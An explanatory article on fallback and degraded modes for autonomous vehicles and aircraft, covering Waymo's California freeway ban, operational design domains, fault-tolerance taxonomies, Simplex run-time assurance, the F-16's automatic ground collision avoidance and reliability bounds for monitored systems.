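# Safe operation with reduced capability: fallback and degraded modes for autonomous systems that are not yet fully assured

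## What is reduced-capability operation, and why is it used?

Reduced-capability operation means running an autonomous system with only some of its functions, or only in certain places and at certain speeds, because nobody has yet shown that the rest is safe or because something has gone wrong. For example, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had driven into construction zones. The taxis can still carry passengers on city streets in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat.

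Most of what engineers and regulators know about reduced-capability operation comes from aircraft and road vehicles. The practice spread to language models in 2026, and some now route certain requests to a weaker model.

Reduced-capability operation covers both standing restrictions and step-downs. A standing restriction is a limit that a regulator or the company sets for all operation because some ability is unproven, such as a ban on driving on freeways or in snow. A step-down happens during operation, for example when a camera fails or fog rolls in and the car slows down, or pulls over and stops.

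In practice, standing restrictions and fallbacks depend on each other. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) prohibits its cars from driving without a human driver when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. But a trip can begin on a dry road and end in a snowfall, so this standing restriction works only if the car can detect the snow and get somewhere safe. Waymo therefore designs the cars to be able to reach a stable, low-risk state whenever they meet conditions outside their limits.

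Some limits are much easier for a machine to detect than others. A car can keep off freeways by consulting a map, but it has to recognise a construction closure from cones, signs and parked trucks, on a road that may have been open the day before. Waymo's cars never had permission to drive into closed work zones, but they apparently did not recognise them reliably. One way to understand the DMV's order is that it replaced a limit the cars kept missing with a cruder one they can easily detect.

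### The basic terms

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. A system can have one without the other, since an authority can certify a system on thin evidence, and a company can hold good evidence that no authority has reviewed.

The words "stated use" are important in both definitions. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of workshops for researchers, industry and government, found that assurance is "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all". An argument that a car is safe holds for the environment and the kinds of fault its authors assumed, and may be worthless outside them. The same is true of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe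 in a defined context. The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving rely on safety cases rather than a single pass mark, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley.

This is why restricting a system helps. If a company cannot show that its car copes with freeway work zones, it can remove freeways from the operating context, and the safety argument no longer depends on claims about freeways. Restricting the car doesn't make it better at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists on city streets, so the company still needs evidence that the car avoids them safely.

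For road vehicles, the context is usually called the operational design domain (ODD). It is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and traffic, in which an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work. The ADS is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within that domain. The ODD that Waymo filed in August 2026 covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all rain and fog. Its main exclusion is widespread snow and ice.

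Engineers do not agree on what an ODD is, though. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, collects six definitions from the literature. Some refer to the conditions in which a system is *designed to function*, others to the conditions in which it *can operate safely*. Waymo's freeway driving shows why the difference matters. Freeways were in the ODD, with the DMV's approval, and a few months later the DMV found driverless operation there to be an imminent hazard. An ODD in the design sense records the conditions the maker intends the system to operate in, and somebody still has to support the claim that the system is safe in them.

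A system is in its nominal mode when it is within its ODD and every intended function is available. A degraded mode is a defined mode with fewer functions or lower performance, and it has its own limits and safety argument. A car that drives on at full speed with a dirty camera is performing worse, but it isn't in a degraded mode, because nobody planned that state or argued that it was safe. A fallback is whatever takes over when the nominal mode can no longer be relied on, such as a simpler controller, a stop, a person or a weaker model.

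As a last resort, a vehicle that cannot continue seeks a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable state in which it is normally stopped. The form this takes depends on the vehicle and on what went wrong. In FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary of automated driving, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, brakes gently and switches on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may stop where it is. The UN rules of 2026 use the name "mitigated risk condition", and the possible end states in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* range from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking spot.

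Law professor Bryant Walker Smith criticized this latitude in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, lets the MRC vary with the failure in the driving system itself. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, and under J3016 it has then reached an MRC. But if whatever state the system can reach counts as an MRC, a badly designed car always succeeds. Smith would therefore separate the *attainable* MRC, the best this system can manage in its present state, from the *expected* MRC, the best a working system could manage in the same vehicle on the same road. After the deer strike, the expected MRC is the shoulder, and the system has failed to reach it, even if stopping in the lane was the right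 thing to do with its remaining sensors.

### When nothing is broken

The deer strike caused a component failure because it disabled sensors that had been working. Autonomous systems also go wrong even when every part works, because the designers did not foresee a situation or the technology cannot handle it. Car makers use separate standards for these two problems. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers what it calls the safety of the intended functionality.

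Waymo's trouble with construction zones looks like this second kind of limitation. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company issued a recall over how its cars detect these zones, and that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to them.

A simple diagnostic check can catch a lidar that has stopped sending data, but not a working lidar whose readings the software misinterprets. So a car can have an excellent procedure for stepping down after a fault and never use it, because its diagnostics detect no fault.

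A fault and a change in surroundings can also combine to reduce a system's capability. Osborne and Hawkins describe a delivery robot under development at the University of York, which the team tested on three awkward objects: a cardboard box, an office chair on castors and a transparent container. No single sensor could detect all three in all lighting conditions. The robot particularly needed its lidar in the dark, so losing that sensor would matter more at night than during the day. For this reason they define a reduced operating domain that a system may enter because of a fault, a change in its surroundings, or both at once. Earlier work by Colwell and colleagues had considered only faults.

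### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have a precise vocabulary for faults, at least. They had long used the terms fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational loosely. Some authors called a system fail-operational if it kept its full function despite a fault, others if it kept only enough function to reach a safe stop. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) set out to standardize the definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*.

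Their definitions depend on whether the system has a fault, whether it can stay in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and how well it does so. A safe state is one in which the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults *f*, the system's operability *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, *p_a(f)*, with the nominal performance, *p_nom*, expected of the system without faults.

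| Term | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p_a(f)* ≥ *p_nom* | Safe, and works as well as required |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p_a(f)* < *p_nom* | Safe, and works less well |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | Safe, but stops doing its job |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | Cannot keep to a safe state |

Suppose a driverless car loses its forward lidar. If its cameras, radar and remaining lidars cover the same view well enough for it to make every trip in its ODD at the usual quality, the car is fail-operational for this fault. If they give it a shorter view ahead, but it can still drive safely at lower speed or on city trips but not freeway ones, it is fail-degraded. If it can no longer make any trip safely but can still stop in a place where it poses no unreasonable risk, it is fail-safe. If it keeps driving without seeing well enough to do so safely,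 or stops where another vehicle is likely to hit it, it is fail-unsafe.

So the same broken part can put a car in any of these classes, depending on what else the car has. Fail-operational behaviour is possible because nominal performance is the level the job requires, which may be well below the most the hardware can deliver. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering driven by two motors. If one motor shuts itself down and the other can supply all the torque the vehicle needs, the steering is fail-operational. If the remaining motor can supply less than that, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The motor that shut itself down is fail-safe in both cases, so the label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

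The classification also depends on which faults occur. The car might be fail-degraded when it loses the lidar and fail-safe when it loses both the lidar and the radar. To call a whole car "fail-operational", one would have to know how it behaves under every combination of faults, and twenty distinct faults give more than a million combinations. Stolte and colleagues call this "challenging to say the least". They also doubt whether one can divide the faults of a real, complex vehicle into distinct units.

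An MRC is not automatically a safe state, because a stopped car may still pose an unacceptable risk. In their driving example, Stolte and colleagues simply assume that the stop has been proven safe. The definitions also rest on the assumption that the designers have specified the system adequately and allowed for all its technological limits. That assumption fails when a fault-free car drives into a work zone.

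Still, the taxonomy makes it easy to see the link between a step-down and a standing restriction. A car that loses its lidar and stops taking freeway trips can make much the same trips as a Waymo in California after the DMV's order. Evidence about city driving applies to both, though it doesn't transfer completely because the first car is also missing a sensor.

### The case for and against limited operation

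The simplest argument for letting a partly proven system work within limits is that people benefit sooner. Until November 2025, Waymo's permitted area in California was mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles. Even so, the company reported more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If the company's figure is roughly right, more people would have been hurt had the cars been kept off city streets until they could handle snow and freeways.

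Reduced-capability operation can also provide evidence for assurance. Topcu and colleagues describe a "chicken-or-egg dilemma": nobody should deploy an autonomous system at scale without proper assurance, but that assurance cannot be complete until the system is deployed at scale. Test tracks and simulations contain only the situations their designers thought of. Topcu and colleagues propose that regulators take calculated risks to resolve the dilemma, and that developers verify a system provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions once it is running. Limited operation is an obvious way to do this. Waymo's freeway service began this way in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) describes a launch for some riders and a gradual extension to more.

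This argument is weaker than it looks, because operating within a limit mostly produces evidence about conditions within that limit. A million city rides provide very little evidence about how a vehicle will handle a closed lane on Route 101 at night, though they provide plenty about city driving. Eventually, someone has to decide to widen the limit based on partly indirect evidence.

Widening the operating limits also exposes people who had no say. The first freeway passengers had opted in to new features, but the workers in the construction zones had not. This seems the most serious objection to limited operation. A limit reduces the number of people at risk and the ways they can be harmed, but those inside it are still exposed to a system whose safety nobody has fully established.

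Critics can also point out that temporary limits tend not to last. A company earns more with each restriction it sheds, and it usually knows more about the system than the regulator does. Waymo's experience in 2026 is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. The company paused freeway rides in May after cars had entered work zones, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed freeway service later in the year. In November three cars drove into a closure near Burlingame. Commercial pressure may have hurried the return, or Waymo's engineers may have believed that the fix worked. Potter gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

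Topcu and colleagues warn that too strong a requirement may stifle the technology, while too weak a one puts the public at risk now. Setting the requirement partly means deciding who can lift a limit, and on what evidence. The DMV's freeway order has no end date, and the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates to the department that its corrective action is effective. That at least leaves the decision with the regulator rather than the company selling the rides.

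## How can a simple verified system back up an unproven one?

Engineers can also build a limit into the machine itself, an approach called run-time assurance. An unproven controller operates the vehicle while a monitor tracks the vehicle's behavior, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified backup before anything goes badly wrong. The safety proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which may be small enough to check thoroughly.

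### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of the idea is the Simplex architecture. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and others proposed the name in 1998, and the computer scientist Lui Sha applied the idea to aerospace in a 2001 paper about "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running.

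Sha (2008) explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified layer allows it to reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. The layer then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter how the fast program fails.

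Physical control is harder, because there is often no way to check that a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the vehicle in a state the simple controller can handle. The system allows commands that would, even clumsy or wasteful ones, and rejects any that might not.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Sha counts the 747 laws as "simple" because they had been in service for over 25 years and engineers understood them well. The normal controller has to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle, so that the secondary controller can take over if needed. The main drawback of Simplex is that a new controller must stay within that range even if it might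 work well outside it, because no verified controller could take over there.

The backup also has to survive any failure of the complex software. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. Otherwise, if the two share a computer and the complex program freezes it, the backup stops too, even if it has no faults of its own.

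### The parts of the aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards body, turned this pattern into a standard for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before flight that each piece of hardware and software meets its safety requirements.

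The unproven part, called the complex function, could be a learned autopilot, an off-the-shelf component whose maker won't release the source code, or even a human pilot. The standard does not require anyone to assure it, but Wong, Schierman and colleagues, in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, recommend verifying it as far as possible.

An input manager validates all sensor data and passes on to the other components only what they can trust. One of its methods is to compare independent measurements using known physics. If satellite navigation shows a drone climbing steadily while the air pressure outside stays constant, at least one reading is wrong.

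The safety monitor uses the validated data to check continuously whether the complex function is misbehaving. It can watch the function's outputs, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. ASTM distinguishes two sets of limits. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, and crossing one counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The monitor acts on a trigger threshold set inside those bounds to leave time to recover. A monitor may contain several smaller monitors that select different actions, but it has to send the switch a single unambiguous choice.

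The switch then passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function, the verified controller that keeps the aircraft in a safe state. The recovery function might return the aircraft to level flight, land it or release a parachute. Some recovery functions hand control back afterwards, while others keep it until the flight ends. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone project, ALAADy, whose recovery function keeps control. If the drone crosses a virtual fence, the system ends the flight so that the drone cannot fly on over a populated area.

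Everything except the complex function must be assured. The standard leaves the level of assurance to a safety assessment, and Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in practice the monitor, switch and other verified parts need the same level that the complex function would have needed on its own. For example, if an autopilot's failure could be catastrophic, aviation rules would put it at level A, the most demanding, so the parts that guard against its failure must reach level A. Run-time assurance therefore applies the same standard of proof, but to parts that are more likely to meet it. Sha describes an existing case in which a flight guidance system too complex to certify above level C sends steering commands to a level A autopilot.

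The guarantee also has to hold everywhere the complex function operates. For every combination of speed, altitude and other conditions, Nagarajan and colleagues require both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation. For example, if a drone's only monitor needs daylight, the drone may fly only by day. The engineering analysis can thus lead to a standing restriction before any regulator asks for one.

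### When to hand over

The monitor must hand over control while the recovery function can still keep the system safe, so the monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong.

A monitor that watches only for violations of the safety requirement will act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the requirement because it has not hit the wall, but it is certain to do so. The paper calls the states that satisfy the requirement now the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller region inside it, from which a given controller can keep satisfying the requirement forever. The monitor therefore has to watch the edge of the safe set.

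For a car whose recovery function is to brake in a straight line, the edge is easy to calculate. During the delay before the brakes bite, the car keeps going at its current speed. Then it slows to a stop. So

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a 0.5-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², the car travels 7.5 m before it begins to slow and about 28 m while braking, about 36 m in all. If a slippery road halves the braking to 2 m/s², the total rises to about 64 m.

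If a stationary lorry is 50 m ahead, the unproven driving software can stay in control for another 14 m or so on the good road, but on the slippery road the monitor should have acted about 14 m earlier. The car's speed and its distance from the lorry are the same in both cases, so the monitor needs information about the road surface to determine whether the car is safe.

The formula also gives a speed limit. A car that can see only 36 m ahead on the slippery road has to drive no faster than about 11 m/s to be able to stop within that distance.

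Real systems need some margin on top of this. The delay includes the time to process the sensor data, make the decision and start the recovery. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car can cover another 1.5 m between checks. Designers also have to assume how hard the car can brake. If they cautiously assume the slippery road every time, the monitor will intervene 28 m too early on the good one, and the car will brake for things its driving software would have handled smoothly. A later section covers how designers choose between missed dangers and false alarms.

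Few machines have a boundary this simple. Wong and colleagues tested run-time assurance in a simulated jet engine, with an advanced controller in charge and a traditional one as the backup. They could use fairly simple limits, such as a fan speed below 4,200 revolutions per minute. But earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the safe region for aircraft in flight depends on many variables at once. When designers cannot define the boundary in advance, they can have the computer predict where the recovery manoeuvre would take the vehicle from its current state. If the predicted path avoids danger, the complex function is allowed to keep running.

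### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The most convincing evidence that this works comes from the F-16 fighter. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 26 percent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot, who may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious, takes the place of the unproven controller.

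The system uses the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does this at the last moment when the manoeuvre will still work. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre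 and pulled up harder himself.

A NASA presentation (2009) ranks three requirements for a collision avoidance system: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. The FAA VAIL project explains that a needless pull-up could distract or disorient a pilot, and that the system does nothing unless the danger is clearly real and intervening would clearly help. The system therefore triggers late. An earlier trigger would catch more marginal cases, but it would also take control from pilots who knew what they were doing.

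Pilot override also carries a risk, because a recovery function that waits until the last moment leaves little room for interference. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that the test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. The team changed its mind after tests showed that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude, and that a timing difference of 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet.

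Published tallies of saves differ, probably because they date from different years. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly safe when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. Popular Science describes two cases from 2020 in which the pilot woke up during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving both pilots' lives.

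Testers had also tried the system thoroughly before it entered service. By 2009, after 22 years of development, it had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995, it prevented the loss of the test aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 recoveries in another project in 2010. It also reports later changes to the predictions and altitude margins, partly to reduce needless activations.

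Demand for the system is still growing. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026). Israel's air force will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up installation on Taiwanese F-16s after one crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The two countries have been testing new flight software since July.

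The F-16's record shows that a verified monitor and a simple manoeuvre can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller, but the same design wouldn't necessarily make a learned autopilot safe. A trained fighter pilot is right nearly all the time, so it makes sense for Auto GCAS to do nothing when the danger is uncertain. If an unproven neural network were flying, doing nothing would leave it in control when nobody could tell whether the aircraft was about to crash. Designers would probably have to make the monitor intervene earlier and accept more needless interventions.

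### Backing up a neural network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried run-time assurance on a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. A bad estimate could send the aircraft off the pavement. Standard software checks cannot rule this out, because they rely on tracing code back to requirements, and nothing in a neural network's code corresponds to a requirement.

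The team therefore added three independent estimates of how far the aircraft was from the centreline. One used satellite navigation, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third used measurements of acceleration. A selector continually picked the estimate with the highest confidence. The system used that estimate to predict where the aircraft would end up if it stopped, and ordered it to carry on normally, slow down or halt.

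The slow mode shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to improve its estimate, and allows the monitors' confidence to rise. As a result, the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops, which matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway obstructs others. The team generated the selector and the command-issuing software from formal specifications, along with proofs that both were correct.

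To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. In one run, it learned only from morning images and then had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. In another, it learned from afternoon images and had to guide the aircraft at noon. The monitors intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the architecture can contain a plausible and fairly serious failure of the network. But the team chose that failure, and a few demonstration runs cannot establish how often the monitors would miss a failure.

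Researchers still use Simplex for learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for a run-time layer because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. *GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents, with a rules engine that determines when a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm should take over. Neither approach has a flight record comparable to the F-16's.

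### How much does the backup add?

Suppose a complex controller and its backup each fail on one demand in a thousand. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as when a reactor overheats and must be shut down. The two will fail together more often than once in a million demands, the figure found by multiplying their failure rates, because demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

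Suppose 99 percent of demands are easy and neither controller ever fails on them, while on the other 1 percent each fails one time in ten. Each controller then fails on one demand in a thousand overall, as before. Both fail on one in a hundred of the hard demands, or one in 10,000 of all demands. This is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though the two controllers fail independently on any given hard demand.

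*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a valid way to multiply probabilities for the two channels. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one can sensibly ask how likely it is to be perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs.

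When a simple channel B backs up a complex channel A, the system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, it never fails, so neither does the system. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case for an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. The system's chance of failing on a given demand is therefore at most the chance that A fails on that demand and B is imperfect.

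These two probabilities can be multiplied, because B's perfection is a fact about its design and stays the same from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect tells you nothing about whether this particular demand will defeat A. The bound is therefore

chance of system failure per demand ≤ chance that A fails × probability that B is not perfect

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and there is a 1 percent chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

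Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the step with coloured balls. One urn holds all the demands the system might meet, with black balls for those on which A fails. A second urn holds all the programs B's developers might have written, with black balls for the faulty ones. A draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. If both channels were described by ordinary failure rates instead, there would be only one draw from one urn, because both face the same demand.

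The argument assumes that the two probabilities are known, but in practice they are not. If A fails during testing, an assessor may reasonably wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and whether the developers of B made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C*, the probability that some common cause makes both channels fail. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and conservative value, which raises the total in the example to about two in 100,000. *C* also limits how much improving the channels can help. If both improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

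The probability that B is imperfect is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby thought values between 0.01 and 0.0001 were credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such a number. Testing does not easily settle the question either, because a long run without failures could mean that B is perfect or only that it fails very rarely. A later section discusses how much evidence is enough.

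### When the backup can also do harm

A shutdown system normally waits for a demand and then puts the plant into a safe state. A monitor on an aircraft instead watches a controller that runs all the time, and raises an alarm so that something else can take over. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm.

The bound for missed dangers is much the same as before. Suppose a controller violates a safety requirement once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such violations. Dangerous failures that the monitor misses then occur at most once in 10 million hours, plus any caused by faults in sensors or other equipment that the controller and monitor share. In a Simplex system, the calculation must also cover the switch and the recovery function, because a correct alarm is no use if the recovery fails.

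Adding a monitor creates a new risk of needless trips. Since the monitor alone causes them, the main controller's good record does not reduce this risk. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that when a needless trip is dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely trip needlessly. If a needless trip only makes the pilots run through a checklist, a much weaker claim is enough.

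American Airlines Flight 903 shows how bad the effects can be when a monitor trips needlessly. In May 1997 the crew of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor wrongly registered a failure in one of the aircraft's data connections. This triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor was working as designed. It was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as bad data, but the stalling aircraft really was rolling that fast.

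### Shared sensors, unforeseen hazards and missing backups

Flight 903 illustrates perhaps the most serious objection to run-time assurance. A monitor checks only the properties its designers chose, so a proof that the software is correct is of little help if they chose the wrong ones or if nobody thought of a hazard. The driverless taxis that entered construction closures in California might have passed every check on speed and stopping distance, since a car can roll slowly into a closed lane without coming close to hitting anything.

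Littlewood and Rushby argue that designers should take the monitored properties from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the requirements for individual components. Their example is an Airbus A340 flying over Europe in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A monitor checking those commands would have found nothing wrong, whereas one checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm early in the flight.

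This is good advice, because a monitor that checks outcomes can catch failures whose causes nobody predicted. But someone still has to anticipate the outcome. A rule against entering closed lanes would solve the taxis' problem only if the monitor could recognise a closed lane, which the driving software had trouble doing.

Another objection is that the monitor and the complex function often rely on the same sensors. If a faulty sensor shows a clear road, the driving software will carry on and the monitor will not intervene. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of filtering false spikes out of sensor data. Sensor processing like this can make a whole system fail even when the computers using the data are designed differently.

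The standard's input manager is one protection against shared failures, and using different kinds of sensors is another. In the taxiing demonstration, low sun could disrupt both the neural network and the vision monitor, because both use camera images, but it would not affect satellite navigation. Identical copies offer much less protection. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy.

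The recovery function may also depend on the vehicle being undamaged. A car with damaged brakes cannot brake at 4 m/s², so a monitor that relies on that rate will hand over too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) is a version of Simplex that estimates how far the vehicle is departing from its expected behaviour. It can switch to the backup controller based on that estimate as well as at the usual boundary. The backup controller tolerates a class of physical failures, but damage outside that class remains a problem.

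Finally, some tasks may have no simple safe controller. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. They can for taxiing, because halting is simple and usually safe, but an aircraft in the air cannot halt. A car among workers and machinery might need to maneuver its way out, and a controller able to do that would need much of the perception that nobody had managed to verify.

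Designers can sometimes get around this by using a mature backup instead of a simple one, as Boeing did with the 747's control laws. They can also use a backup that guards only part of the task. A drone's recovery function might be unable to deliver the parcel but still able to keep the drone away from a town. ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, though people have limits, which a later section covers. Where none of these options is available, the coverage rule requires designers to keep the system out of that situation.

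## How is a degraded mode designed?

A recovery function often runs for only a few seconds, until the aircraft is level or the car has stopped. A degraded mode has to keep the vehicle working, perhaps for the rest of a trip, so its designers need to show that driving on is safe with the abilities that remain. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List what each function needs.
2. Find out what survives each loss.
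3. Define a mode that uses only the survivors.
4. Derive the mode's limits, such as its top speed and the roads it may use.
5. Show that every transition is safe.
6. Prevent the system from using abilities it no longer has.

The order is rough because an unsafe transition sends the designers back to change the mode.

### What survives a failure

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report that the UK's Department for Transport commissioned on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends a minimum equipment list for each mode. The list names the subsystems that must be free of faults for the vehicle to operate correctly in that mode. A vehicle may have several lists, which its designers combine with different ODDs and sets of driving skills. For example, a shuttle's normal list might include a rear lidar, while the list for a slow mode without lane changes might omit it.

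The designers then go through the ways each item could fail. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that prompts analysts to consider five: an output never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes early, comes late, or has the wrong value. A car loses the use of its radar whether the radar goes silent or reports phantom lorries, but in the second case something has to recognise the phantoms and stop the car from using the radar's data. Parts can also fail together, as when two cameras share a power supply and it fails.

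What survives depends on the weather too. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, give each type of sensor a score between 0 and 1 for each task. For measuring how fast another object is approaching, radar gets 1.00, lidar 0.55 and a camera 0.40. They combine the scores with a formula in which each extra sensor helps less than the one before:

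combined score = 1 − (1 − score of first sensor) × (1 − score of second sensor) × …

In a simplified example, a car has one sensor of each type and a combined score of 1.00 in clear daylight. If the radar fails, the lidar and camera together score 1 − 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.73. Ferreira and Fallahi require a car in degraded mode to keep at least 70 percent of its normal perception performance, so this car just passes. In fog, the lidar's score falls to 0.33 and the camera's to 0.18, so together they score only 0.45. The car can therefore have a degraded mode for radar failure in daylight, but that mode would be unsafe in fog.

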